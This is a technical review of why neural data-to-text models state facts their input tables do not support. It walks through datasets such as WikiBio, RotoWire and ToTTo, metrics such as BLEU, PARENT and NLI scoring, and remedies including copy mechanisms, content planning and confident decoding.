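# Changing Data-to-Text Models to Keep Their Output Faithful to the Input: Architectures, Controlled Generation and the Cost of Retraining

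## What is data-to-text generation, and why do its models write things the data do not say?

Data-to-text generation is the task of producing natural-language text from structured input, such as a table, a set of database records or a graph of facts. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024), which surveys 90 papers, lists weather forecasts, sports news, financial reports and health care among the task's uses.

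The earliest data-to-text systems were pipelines. Hand-written rules selected the facts, put them in order, divided them among sentences and chose the words, and blanks in templates were filled directly from the data. This design nearly guarantees that the text is faithful to the data, but somebody has to write new templates for every new subject, and the prose tends to be stiff. Neural networks removed most of that labour by learning the whole mapping from examples. They write fluently, but they also state things that the input does not support.

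The opening example in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021), a table about the track cyclist Kian Emadi, helps show why models write things the data do not say. It comes from WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography (the box of facts beside the article) with the article's first sentence. The table has eight rows. Two give his name, once as Kian Emadi and once in full as Kian Emadi-Coffin. Three give his discipline (track), his role (rider) and his rider type (sprinter). The last three list his current team as "retired", his professional years as "2012-present" and his professional team as Sky Track Cycling.

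The human-written text that accompanies an input is its reference. Here it reads "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist". None of the eight rows contains a birth date or a nationality. A model that learns to reproduce sentences like this one also learns to supply birth dates and nationalities that are not in its input.

### One token at a time

A neural model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual design is an encoder-decoder. The encoder reads the table, flattened into one long sequence with markers between fields and values, and turns each position into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The decoder then writes the sentence one token after another. If x is the table and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the sentence y, the model gives the sentence the probability

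P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the table and everything already written.

Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, describe how a model computes each factor. At step t the decoder forms a vector vₜ = aₜ + hₜ. The first term, aₜ, is a sum of the encoder's vectors, weighted by how much each position in the table counts at that step. These weights are known as attention. The second term, hₜ, represents the sentence so far. The model compares vₜ with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the higher that token's probability. Many models also have a copy mechanism, which lets the decoder take a word directly from the input instead of choosing it from the vocabulary.

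So each word depends on both the table and the sentence so far, and the sum doesn't require the table to contribute much. After "kian emadi (born", those words alone make a date very likely, even if the table doesn't contain one.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the references more probable, by minimizing the sum of −log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) over all tokens of all references. The terms for "british" and "track" count equally in this sum, although the table supports only one of the two words.

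### Unfaithful, untrue, incomplete

A text is faithful if it states only what the input supports, whether or not it is true of the world. Emadi's birth date may well be correct, but a sentence that includes it is unfaithful because the table does not give it. A sentence can also be supported by the input but false. The table lists his current team as "retired" and his professional years as "2012-present", so a sentence saying he still races would be supported by the years but false if he has retired.

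Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish faithfulness from factuality in this way, though they note that some researchers use the words interchangeably. They also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which add something the input neither supports nor rules out. Their example is a basketball report written from a table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. The report gives the team's record as 18-4, which is an intrinsic hallucination. It also says Houston has won two straight games and six of its last seven, which is extrinsic because the table has nothing about earlier games. A reader can catch the wrong record from the table but needs another source to check the winning streak, which may be real.

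Omission is a separate error, in which the text leaves out a fact it should include. Which facts it should include depends on the task. A WikiBio sentence is expected to cover only some of the input, so the Emadi reference is not wrong to leave out his team. When the task is to express every input fact, as with short restaurant descriptions, any missing fact is an error. Rebuffel and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural models on such data mostly omitted facts and seldom invented them. A model can nearly always reduce hallucinations by writing less, but it then risks omitting more facts. "Kian Emadi is a rider", for example, contains no hallucinations but gives only one fact about him. Any claim about reduced hallucination therefore needs to be accompanied by a figure for coverage (how much of the input the text expresses).

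### References that go beyond their tables

The most obvious cause is that many training pairs have a reference text containing content the input does not support, which researchers call divergence. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked three crowd workers about each of a sample of WikiBio pairs and took the majority vote. They found that 62% of the references contained something a reader could not infer from the table. Later papers often cite this figure, but it is less certain than it looks. Agreement among the workers was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) because they differed over what one may reasonably infer. For example, someone who knows that Sky is a British company might accept "british" as something the table supports.

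The 62% also counts whole sentences, most of which the data partly support. Rebuffel and colleagues labelled individual words automatically and found that 23.82% of the words in the references lacked support. For a standard encoder-decoder with attention and copying, trained on those same references, the rate was 4.20%. Their labels catch only about 60% of the words that human annotators mark, so the true rates are probably higher. A plausible reason for the large gap between the references and the model's output is that much of the extra content is unpredictable. A network cannot predict most people's nicknames or bands, so it learns to repeat only the additions that follow a pattern. Removing the flagged words from the training references cut the same network's rate to 0.74% and made its sentences shorter and plainer, which is fairly direct evidence that divergence between the references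 and the data causes hallucination.

How much divergence a dataset has depends on how its makers obtained the text. Five datasets carry most of the research:

| Dataset | Input | Size | Origin of the references | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | Wikipedia infobox | 728,321 pairs | First sentence of the article | High |
| RotoWire | Basketball box score | About 4,900 summaries | Professional game reports | High |
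| E2E | Restaurant attributes | 50,602 texts for 5,751 inputs | Crowd workers | Moderate |
| WebNLG | Sets of facts from DBpedia | 25,298 texts for 9,674 inputs | Human writers, from the facts | Low |
| ToTTo | Wikipedia table with highlighted cells | 120,761 training pairs | Wikipedia sentences, revised by annotators | Low |

*Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced WikiBio, a dataset that pairs infoboxes with sentences from their articles and was built automatically from a September 2015 copy of English Wikipedia. Building a dataset this way takes little effort and yields natural sentences, but the editors who wrote them did not have to limit themselves to facts in the infobox.

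RotoWire has the same weakness in longer texts. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) introduced it as a collection of professional summaries of NBA games, each of which covers only part of its box score. The writers knew the schedule and the season as well as the numbers, so *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) had to remove content that the box scores do not support. *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) found a different flaw: some games have two summaries, one in the training data and the other in the validation or test data. In that paper's re-collected version, a game has on average 644 data records and a summary of 384 tokens, so a model has many records to choose from and many chances to make errors.

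The text in WebNLG and E2E was written for the datasets rather than collected from existing sources. For WebNLG, people wrote sentences from a few triples taken from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio). For E2E, crowd workers wrote restaurant descriptions, partly from pictures. *The E2E Dataset* (2017) describes the dataset as ten times larger than those then in common use in its field. E2E is usually called "clean", but its references can include details that are not in the input. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reprints a reference for a pub called The Cambridge Blue. The input lists English food and a cheap price range, but the crowd worker wrote of "delicious Tuscan Beef" at £10.50.

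Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built *ToTTo* to provide natural sentences without the noise. They had annotators revise existing Wikipedia sentences in steps. The annotators highlighted the table cells that supported a sentence, deleted unsupported phrases, replaced pronouns with names and repaired the grammar. One original sentence said that the sprinter Gabriele Becker was selected for the 1995 World Championships after winning a German under-23 title, which was not in the table. The final sentence says only that she competed at those championships, individually and in the relay. Average sentence length fell from 26.6 tokens to 17.4.

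### Hallucination with clean references

Divergence does not fully explain hallucination, because models hallucinate even when trained on ToTTo, whose references rarely diverge from the data. Parikh and colleagues trained two versions of an encoder-decoder on ToTTo, both starting from BERT, a pretrained language model. Annotators read 500 outputs from each version and judged 76.2% and 73.6% of them faithful, compared with 93.6% of the references, so the models were unfaithful roughly four times as often as the references. One output reversed the result of a rugby match in the 1939 Currie Cup, and another turned two storage sizes, 512 megabytes and 1 gigabyte, into "there were 512 microdrive models in 2000: 1 gigabyte".

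Faulty inputs may account for part of this. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) describes ToTTo's inputs as often problematic, and cites earlier work that found relevant cells left unhighlighted. A model that receives only the highlighted cells cannot faithfully report facts from the others. But missing input does not explain why a model would report a storage size as a number of models.

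Tian and colleagues locate the fault in the decoder. In their example, a WikiBio table about Frank Lino gives his name, birth date, birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". A standard model with a copy mechanism described him as "an American criminal defense attorney". The reference text says he was a captain in the Bonanno crime family, which is not in the table either. They conjecture that the model generated the profession from the preceding words without attending to the table, since "criminal" makes "defense" likely and "criminal defense attorney" is a fluent phrase. In a model they modified to make attention measurable, words supported by the table had attention scores of about 0.6 to 0.9, and hallucinated words about 0.2 to 0.5. This fits the conjecture but does not prove it, because harmless filler words such as "born" and "is" also score low.

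Other features of training can also contribute to hallucination. During training the decoder always continues a correct, human-written beginning, but in use it continues its own output, so an early mistake can lead to more. Ji and colleagues call this exposure bias, and add that sampling tokens at random, a common way to make text more varied, is associated with more hallucination. Pretraining can also contribute, because a large model learns facts from its pretraining text and may reproduce them instead of the facts in the input. The ToTTo results hint at this. One of the two versions started from a BERT trained on books, and the other from a BERT trained on books and Wikipedia, the source of the tables. On tables unlike those in the training set, the version with Wikipedia was less faithful, at 66.6% against 74.2%.

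### Scoring a text against its data

For years the standard measure was BLEU, which came from machine translation. It counts how many of the output's n-grams (runs of one to four words) also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. Of the 90 papers that Osuji and colleagues reviewed, 80 used it. BLEU does not check the output against the input table, so an output scores higher for guessing "british" for Emadi and lower for correctly mentioning Sky Track Cycling.

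Dhingra and colleagues show that BLEU can score a false text above accurate ones. Their example is a table about the drummer Michael Dahlquist, who was born in Seattle. The reference text says he was in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table does not mention. They wrote three candidate texts. The one that falsely put him in the Grateful Dead scored 0.79, the one that said only that he was a drummer scored 0.71, and the one that called him a drummer from Seattle scored 0.73.

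Their alternative, PARENT, compares the output with both the reference and the table. Its precision gives an n-gram full credit if the reference contains it. Otherwise the n-gram earns w, an estimate of the probability that the table supports it. In the simplest version w is the share of the n-gram's words that occur anywhere in the table, so "track cyclist" gets 1/2 for Emadi, whose table has "track" and "cycling" but no "cyclist". Recall has two parts. The first measures how much of the reference the output reproduces, with each n-gram weighted by w, so that Emadi's birth date drops out. The second measures how much of the table's content the output contains. PARENT combines them as

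recall = (recall against reference)^(1−λ) × (recall against table)^λ

where λ sets the balance, and the final score is the F-score of precision and recall. The three Dahlquist texts get 0.76, 0.82 and 0.84, which is the right order.

Across four very different types of system, PARENT's correlation with human preferences was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 settings of a single network, the correlations were 0.76 for PARENT and 0.41 for BLEU. ROUGE, another overlap measure, had a negative correlation across those settings, so tuning by ROUGE could select a worse model. On individual pairs of texts, PARENT agreed with people only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it is suited to comparing systems but is a poor guide to the quality of any one sentence.

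PARENT also fails to penalize some unsupported words, because it gives full credit for any match with the reference. The unsupported "british" therefore does not lower the Emadi output's precision. Dhingra and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a system is unlikely to produce the same extra words as the reference. That is surely right for "Silkworm", but it is less convincing for a nationality, which a model can guess with some success.

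The natural language inference (NLI) score needs no reference texts. NLI is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turn each input fact into a simple sentence and use an existing NLI model to check whether each fact follows from the generated text, which detects omissions, and whether the text follows from all the facts together, which detects hallucinations. Take the facts that Blue Spice is a pub and is in the riverside area, and the output "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives a 4% probability that "Blue Spice is a pub" follows from the output, so that fact counts as omitted. It gives an 11% probability that the output follows from the facts, which don't mention children, so the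 output counts as hallucinated.

On system outputs for E2E, this method agreed with expert annotation 97.8% of the time on whether a text had any error. On the more varied human-written E2E texts, it agreed 70.0% of the time. It has trouble with paraphrase, for instance when "cheap" stands for a price below £20, and it judges the whole text without locating the wrong word. It also does not reliably separate contradiction from addition. The inference model gave an 87% probability that a sentence contradicted the pub fact, when the sentence only left it out. When the writer can choose which facts to include, as in WikiBio and RotoWire, the check for omissions does not apply unless the selection is known in advance.

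Researchers treat human rating as the final authority, but it has problems too. Osuji and colleagues found no standard procedure and no agreed names for what annotators rate. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 WebNLG cases in which their score and the crowd's ratings disagreed, and concluded that the crowd had been wrong in 42. People tended to mark down texts that were accurate but badly written. Ratings also depend on the instructions. Dhingra and colleagues told their workers to count any addition against a text, even a true one. Parikh and colleagues and Tian and colleagues accepted a statement if either the table or a reference supported it, and under that rule "british" is faithful. Percentages of faithful output from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

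Even so, judging sentences by the lenient rule reveals unfaithful output that BLEU misses. In the WikiBio tests by Tian and colleagues, a model built around the structure of tables had a higher BLEU than a plainer model with a copy mechanism (45.36 against 41.07), but annotators found fewer of its sentences faithful (66.4% against 79.6%).

### What one can change

Ji and colleagues sort the remedies into those that work on the data and those that work on the model or its decoding. For anyone who already runs a system, it is more useful to sort them by whether they change the network. Some methods change its structure, for example by adding several parallel decoders and mixing their states. The new parts start without useful weights, so the network needs training before it can write anything. Other methods don't change the model. They check candidate words while it writes, give a general-purpose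 language model better instructions, or use a program of explicit rules instead.

Some methods fall between these, keeping the model's structure but changing its training. Katja Filippova, for instance, adds a value to each training input that indicates how noisy its reference is. Ji and colleagues correctly observe that this requires no change to the model's structure, but it still takes work to adopt. A model trained without these values has not learned to use them, so someone has to label the data, retrain the model and test it again before it can replace the one in use.

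## How can a network be built so that its words come from the data?

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers tried several ways of changing the network so that more of its words would come from the data. The simplest is to add a copy mechanism. Content planning makes the network choose and order its facts before it writes. Confident decoding trains it to avoid words that come from neither the table nor ordinary phrasing. Large pretrained transformers have since mostly replaced these designs, which date from a time when people trained data-to-text models from scratch, or nearly so. But the experiments are still the clearest record of which errors a change of structure can and cannot remove.

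### Copying words from the input

An ordinary decoder picks every word from a fixed vocabulary. This works badly for names, because a name like "emadi" may appear in the training data only once or not at all. In *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) let the decoder also copy pieces of the input into the output. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) built a simpler version, the pointer-generator, to summarize news articles. Tian and colleagues later used it as a baseline for generating text from tables.

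At each step the pointer-generator computes two sets of numbers that an ordinary network also has. P_vocab(w) is the probability of the word w in the vocabulary, and aᵢ is the share of attention on position i of the input. It then computes one more number, p_gen, which lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the next word depends on the vocabulary. This number is a function of the attended content, the decoder's current state and the previous word. The probability of w is

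P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (sum of aᵢ over all positions i that hold w)

Suppose the decoder has written "kian" and the next word should be "emadi". The name is rare, so its vocabulary probability is only 0.001. But 0.7 of the attention is on "emadi" in the table, and p_gen is 0.2. Then

P(emadi) = 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0002 + 0.56 ≈ 0.56

Nearly all of this probability comes from the table. If the vocabulary did not contain "emadi", the first term would be zero and the result would hardly change.

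The pointer added only 1,153 weights to See and colleagues' network of about 21.5 million, and training took three days and four hours instead of four days and 14 hours. The pointer also removed a common error, in which the network replaces an unusual word with a more familiar one. One article reported that Nigeria's new president was confident his administration could "thwart criminals". The ordinary network wrote that the administration would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy", while the pointer-generator kept the original phrase.

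The network copied more than its designers wanted. By the end of training p_gen had settled at about 0.53, but when the network wrote on its own the average fell to 0.17. It copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for human summaries. Copying is less of a problem with tables, which contain few whole sentences. On WikiBio, Tian and colleagues found the pointer-generator the most faithful of the four ordinary models they tested, though one in five of its sentences still contained something unsupported. They think the copy mechanism is probably why it did better than the others.

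Copying cannot prevent invented phrases, because the decoder still needs the formula's vocabulary term for words such as "born" and "is", which tables rarely contain. Any other word in the vocabulary can enter the same way. For example, if p_gen is 0.9 after "american criminal defense" and the vocabulary probability of "attorney" is 0.8, "attorney" gets a probability of at least 0.72, although it appears nowhere in Frank Lino's table. The network also doesn't always copy when it could. One WikiBio table gave a Delaware politician's district as "3rd", but the pointer-generator wrote "district 41".

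Copying also does nothing to put a name or number in its proper role. The sum in the formula runs over the positions that hold a particular word, regardless of whose name or score it is. *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Puduppully and Lapata, 2021) gives an example from a basketball model with a copy mechanism. The Lakers had made 24% of their three-point shots and the Jazz 30%, but the model gave both teams 30%. The paper suggests that the model copied the Jazz's figure because 24% was lower than it would usually predict. The sentence was false even though every word in it could have come from the table. In news summarization, *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) also traced factual errors to attention that moved wrongly from one part of the article to another.

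*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* tried to teach the network which player or team each number belongs to. In its conditional version of copying, the network first decides whether to copy, and if it does, it chooses only among the records instead of the whole vocabulary. During training, a record counts as the source of a number only if the sentence also names the player or team the record is about. This trains the network directly to match numbers to names, but it did not learn to do this very well. A report it generated on a game between the Washington Wizards and the Denver Nuggets included the claim that "the Nuggets were led by the duo of John Wall and Bradley Beal", who both played for Washington.

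The same paper introduced a way to count such errors, called relation generation. An extraction model finds each pair of a name and a value in the text and predicts what kind of statistic connects them, for example (Miami Heat, 95, points). Precision is the percentage of extracted facts that the table contains. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018) corrected a bug in the scoring code and measured a precision of 74.80% for the earlier paper's best copying model. A set of eight template sentences scored 99.94%.

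### Planning before writing

A plain encoder-decoder has to choose among the hundreds of records of a RotoWire game again at every word. The old rule-based pipelines avoided this by settling the content first. Puduppully and colleagues brought that step back inside a neural network. If r is the set of records, z a content plan and y the text, their model divides the task as

P(y | r) = Σ P(z | r) × P(y | r, z)

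where the sum runs over all possible plans. There are far too many plans to add up, so in use the model searches for the most probable plan and then for the most probable text given that plan.

The network first builds a vector for each record from the kind of statistic, the player or team, the value, and whether the player is on the home or visiting side. A selection gate then compares the record with all the others, because the importance of one statistic depends on the rest. If a player scored heavily, for example, a reporter will probably mention the player's shooting and rebounds as well. The gate multiplies each element of the record's vector by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens records that seem less relevant.

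The next component, the planner, is a recurrent network, which works through a sequence step by step and carries a vector from each step to the next. At each step it points to one record, which becomes its input for the following step. For a game that Boston won 105-99 in Indiana, the plan behind the human report begins Boston, Celtics, 105, Indiana, Pacers, 99. An encoder-decoder then reads the finished plan and writes the report. It attends only to the planned records and can copy values only from them.

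The planner needs example plans to learn from, and RotoWire has none. Puduppully and colleagues therefore ran an extraction model over the human reports and used the extracted facts, in the order they appeared, as the plans. The extraction model was 94% accurate on test cases and found about 80% of the facts it should have, so the training plans contain mistakes.

With planning, precision on the test set rose from 74.80% to 87.47%. The reports also contained more facts that the table supports, an average of 34.28 instead of 23.72, so the model did not become more precise by writing less. On the development set, an encoder-decoder with conditional copying had a precision of 75.08%. Adding the selection gate alone raised this to 80.55%, the planner alone to 84.85%, and both together to 87.51%. Changing the type of copy mechanism made almost no difference.

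Of the facts that human readers could check, about 25% contradicted the table in the unplanned reports and 16% in the planned ones, which agrees well with the automatic score. The number of contradictions per sentence fell less, from 1.09 to 0.90, but the planned sentences also had more correct facts, 4.90 against 3.19.

#### How a bad plan affects the text

Each entry in a plan points to a real record, so a plan cannot contain a false number. But it can leave out important facts, include trivial ones, or put them in an odd order. These faults pass into the text because the writing stage follows the plan closely. In Puduppully and colleagues' model, more than 93% of the planned records appeared in the report, and more than 85% of the facts in the report came from the plan. The planner was much less reliable, as only 38% of the records it chose were in the human report, and it chose only 54%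 of the records in that report.

They also gave the writing stage plans extracted from the human reports, to simulate a planner that made no mistakes. The share of reported facts that the human writer had also chosen rose from 33.5% to 88.5%, but relation-generation precision rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. So a better planner would not have removed most of the remaining false statements, which arose when the network turned a plan into sentences. One planned report correctly gave the Golden State Warriors' record as 10-2, then in the same sentence gave it as 6-6, which was the Boston Celtics' record.

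A fixed plan also cannot adjust to what the text has already covered. In *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) kept the original plan but recalculated the weight of each planned record before every word. Precision rose from 87.47% to 89.3%. They also tried training the network to reconstruct the planned records from the decoder's internal states, so that those states would have to retain the details. Human judges rated this version more faithful, but it reported fewer facts, and its automatically measured precision on the test set was no higher.

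#### Planning by paragraph

Puduppully and Lapata got a much larger gain by planning in bigger units. They observed that about 92% of the paragraphs in RotoWire reports are about one player or a pair of players, sometimes with their teams. Their system lists every such combination for a game and writes out its statistics as a string of labels and values. A planner then chooses a sequence of these strings, one for each paragraph, which they call a macro plan. A separately trained encoder-decoder, again with copying, turns the plan into a report.

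Precision on RotoWire reached 97.6%. The same kind of encoder-decoder without the planner reached 81.3%, even though its input was simplified to list only the four best players. On MLB, a dataset of longer baseball reports, the gap was small, with 94.4% for the model with the planner and 92.7% for the one without. The planner again left out content. Its plans included 73% of the players and teams in the human plans for RotoWire, and 63% of the players, teams and events in those for MLB. Since the RotoWire text matched its plan almost perfectly, players and teams missing from the plan were also missing from the report.

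The writing stage still confused roles when its input was long. A baseball plan is about 3,100 tokens long, and one report described a hit against the pitcher Joe Blanton as one against Alan Embree, who pitched in the following play. Puduppully and Lapata attribute such errors to attention being spread too thinly over the plan.

Puduppully, Fu and Lapata (2022), in *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, stopped making the whole plan in advance. Their model chooses the material for one paragraph, writes the paragraph, and uses both to choose what comes next. If zᵗ is the plan for paragraph t and yᵗ its text, the model multiplies two probabilities for every paragraph:

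P(zᵗ | earlier plans and paragraphs, data) × P(yᵗ | zᵗ, earlier plans and paragraphs, data)

During training, a second component reads each human-written paragraph and guesses its plan, and the planner learns to choose the same plan without seeing the paragraph. Plans derived automatically from the human reports make training more stable. Errors in the writing component can now affect the planner, as well as the reverse, but the model no longer has to work with one very long plan.

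The 2022 paper scored all of these systems the same way. The unplanned model in the table below scores higher than 74.80% because it is an improved re-implementation of the earlier copying model.

| System | RotoWire precision (%) | MLB precision (%) | German RotoWire precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Encoder-decoder with copying, no plan | 82.6 | 91.3 | 59.3 |
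| Plan made of single records | 87.6 | 81.3 | 52.5 |
| Macro plan | 97.6 | 94.4 | 49.7 |
| Sequential plan | 97.6 | 95.9 | 91.8 |

Planning does not always help. On MLB, the plan made of single records was 10 points worse than no plan at all. On the German dataset, which has only 242 training games, both designs that fix the plan in advance were less accurate than the unplanned model. The sequential model did far better there, although few facts were extracted from its German reports, partly because of a bug in the German extraction model. With a tenth of the English RotoWire training data, the sequential model reached 92.1%, against 47.1% for the macro planner. A variant that picked its paragraph plans at random scored only 80.2% on the full English dataset, so a poor enough plan can make the text less accurate as well as less relevant.

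#### What the precision score misses

These high percentages show mainly that the models seldom contradict the table. A faithful text must also avoid adding facts the table does not support, which these measures can miss. Relation generation checks pairs of names and values against the kinds of statistic in the table, so it may not count a statement about anything else, such as a winning streak or the next opponent. The human readers in the 2021 and 2022 studies counted supported and contradicted facts but were told to ignore unsupported ones.

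Even the "perfect" template system has a hallucination written into its last sentence. Puduppully and colleagues print its reports on two unrelated games. Both end with the winning team about to play at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the losing team about to visit the Bulls, although the box score does not list future games.

Networks with a planning step also produce false fixtures, and these are more varied. One report by Chen and colleagues' model stated that the Golden State Warriors would next play on the road against the Golden State Warriors. Using an automatic error detector, Puduppully, Fu and Lapata found 2.70 wrong numbers per report from the sequential planner, compared with 8.11 from the model without planning. Wrong names fell much less, from 8.29 to 6.56, and most of those that remained concerned the next games. The macro planner had fewer wrong names, 4.60, partly because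 it tended to give the next game of only one team. Planning seems to have helped the networks use the facts in the data, but it did not prevent them from generating statements when the data had no relevant facts.

### Confident decoding

Tian and colleagues targeted unsupported words directly. They reasoned that a legitimate word either conveys information, in which case the decoder should be attending to the table, or belongs to the ordinary frame of the sentence, like "born" or "is", and needs no support. A word that does neither is suspect. To apply this idea, they had to measure how much each word depends on the table, which cannot be done cleanly with an ordinary decoder.

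In the decoder's sum vₜ = aₜ + hₜ, only aₜ should carry information from the table. Ordinary attention weights always add up to 1, so the decoder takes in something from the table even when nothing there is relevant. Many decoders also feed each attention result back into the recurrent network, so information from the table ends up in hₜ too. Tian and colleagues changed both the attention weights and this feedback.

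They let the weights add up to less than 1 by putting an extra 1 in the denominator:

weight of position s = exp(score of s) / (1 + Σ exp(scores of all positions))

Suppose a table has three positions and the exponentials of their scores are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. Ordinary attention would divide by 0.25 and give weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The new formula divides by 1.25 and gives 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, which add up to only 0.2, so the decoder can largely ignore the table when nothing in it fits. The model also no longer feeds the previous attention result into the recurrent network, so hₜ depends only on the words already written.

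With the two sources apart, they define the attention score as

A = ‖a‖ / (½ × (‖a‖ + ‖h‖ + ‖v‖))

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A is 0 if nothing comes from the table and 1 if everything does. If a has length 3 and h has length 4, and they are at right angles, v has length 5 and A is 3 / 6 = 0.5. In a model with a copy mechanism, the chance of copying counts in full, so the score becomes p_gen × A + (1 − p_gen).

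The second ingredient is P_B, the word's probability under a base language model, a small recurrent network meant to learn only sentence frames. An ordinary language model would also learn facts. If the only Walter in the training data is a pilot, it may learn "Walter is a pilot" as a fixed phrase. To prevent this, the base model receives the preceding words blended with a placeholder that is the same for every word. The more a word depended on the table, the more the placeholder replaces it, so "Walter" looks much like any other name.

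The confidence score combines the two:

C = A + (1 − A) × P_B

Suppose a frame word such as "born" has an attention score of A = 0.3. The base model predicts it with probability P_B = 0.9, so C = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. An unsupported profession may have the same attention score, but it is hard to predict from the sentence frame. With P_B = 0.02, C = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 0.31. The attention score alone could not have distinguished these words. A supported profession with A = 0.8 would have C ≈ 0.80 even with P_B = 0.02.

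#### Training on the parts worth trusting

The confidence score has weights of its own, and nobody has labelled which words in WikiBio to trust. Tian and colleagues therefore let the model learn the labels as it trains. For each reference sentence, it goes through the words and randomly keeps or skips each one, with

probability of keeping = C^ρ / (C^ρ + γ)

The model also learns ρ and γ. They start at 0 and 1, which gives every word a 50% chance of being kept. On WikiBio, ρ rose to about 3.4, making the odds of keeping the frame word above about 40 times the odds of keeping the unsupported profession. The encoder-decoder trains only on the words that remain. If the reference calls someone a stage and film actor and the table does not mention stage or film, the model gradually learns to skip those two words.

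There is an obvious danger that the model will find it easiest to skip nearly everything. The full training objective guards against this. It minimizes the average of

log Q(z | y, x) − log P(z | x)

where z is the sampled part of the reference y, Q is the probability of that sample and P is the probability the encoder-decoder gives it. The second term rewards samples that the network can predict from the table x. The first term pushes up the confidence of skipped words, which works against skipping too freely. The exact average would require going through every possible selection of words, so the training procedure draws eight samples for each reference.

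The finished model also uses the score when it generates text, through a learned correction that slightly raises the probability of high-confidence words. In one version, the decoder produces a null token in place of any word whose confidence falls below a threshold, continues from there, and removes the null tokens when the sentence is complete. This lets the decoder get past a doubtful point without inventing something or stopping early.

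#### Results on WikiBio and WebNLG

Tian and colleagues applied the method to two networks and had annotators judge 500 sentences from each version. Coverage is the share of table cells whose information appears in the sentence. Fluency counts only the sentences with the top grade.

| Model | Faithful (%) | Coverage (%) | Fluent (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 79.6 | 39.4 | 93.6 | 19.1 |
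| Pointer-generator, confident decoding | 86.8 | 37.8 | 94.6 | 17.0 |
| BERT encoder with recurrent decoder | 75.6 | 38.4 | 95.2 | 20.1 |
| The same, confident decoding, null threshold 0.5 | 79.4 | 38.7 | 97.0 | 19.3 |
| The same, null threshold 0.8 | 84.8 | 38.7 | 89.6 | 18.7 |
| The same, null threshold 0.8, reward for length | 80.8 | 40.2 | 85.4 | 21.4 |

The pointer-generator produced about a third fewer unfaithful sentences (13.2% instead of 20.4%), the only improvement marked as statistically significant. Its sentences were two words shorter and covered slightly less of the input table. BLEU fell from 41.07 to 38.10, as one would expect from a model that no longer generates guesses at the extra content in the references. On the other network, the mild threshold slightly improved faithfulness, coverage and fluency. The stricter threshold improved faithfulness more, but one sentence in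 ten was less than fully fluent.

The sample outputs show this trade-off. For Frank Lino, the confident pointer-generator dropped the false profession and wrote that he "is an American." The table for Constant Vanden Stock, a Belgian football president, lists no nationality or occupation. The ordinary pointer-generator called him an American figure skater, while the confident one gave his dates and broke off after "was a". The other confident network, at the mild threshold, called him an American politician. Its versions also repeated a baseline error that put the Australian footballer Rohan Robertson at Carlton, a club his table does not name. The method is therefore better at detecting a missing fact than at writing a fluent sentence without it, and a strong enough pattern in the training data can still produce an unsupported claim that the score fails to catch.

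Removing one component at a time showed that both the confidence score and the training on sampled words raised PARENT precision. It was 79.52 for the full method, 78.77 when the model's ordinary word probability replaced the confidence score, and 78.25 without the sampling. The correction during writing barely raised it.

The test on WebNLG, whose references rarely go beyond their inputs, was meant only to check that the method does no harm. BLEU was 65.58 with confident decoding, 65.15 with just the modified attention and 65.35 with ordinary attention. These scores support the claim that the changes are safe with clean data, but none of the WebNLG measures tests faithfulness. A later human evaluation compared the method with control tags on noisy data, and is covered in the discussion of control tags.

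### After pretrained transformers

Large pretrained transformers do not need a copy mechanism to produce a rare name, because they can spell almost any name from the word pieces in their vocabularies. They also have many sets of attention weights spread over many layers, with no obvious one to copy from. Confident decoding is harder to adapt to them than copying, because it depends on a vector hₜ that contains nothing from the table, and a transformer mixes the input with the text so far in layer after layer. Tian and colleagues thought their score could be extended to other decoders, but they defined it only for recurrent ones.

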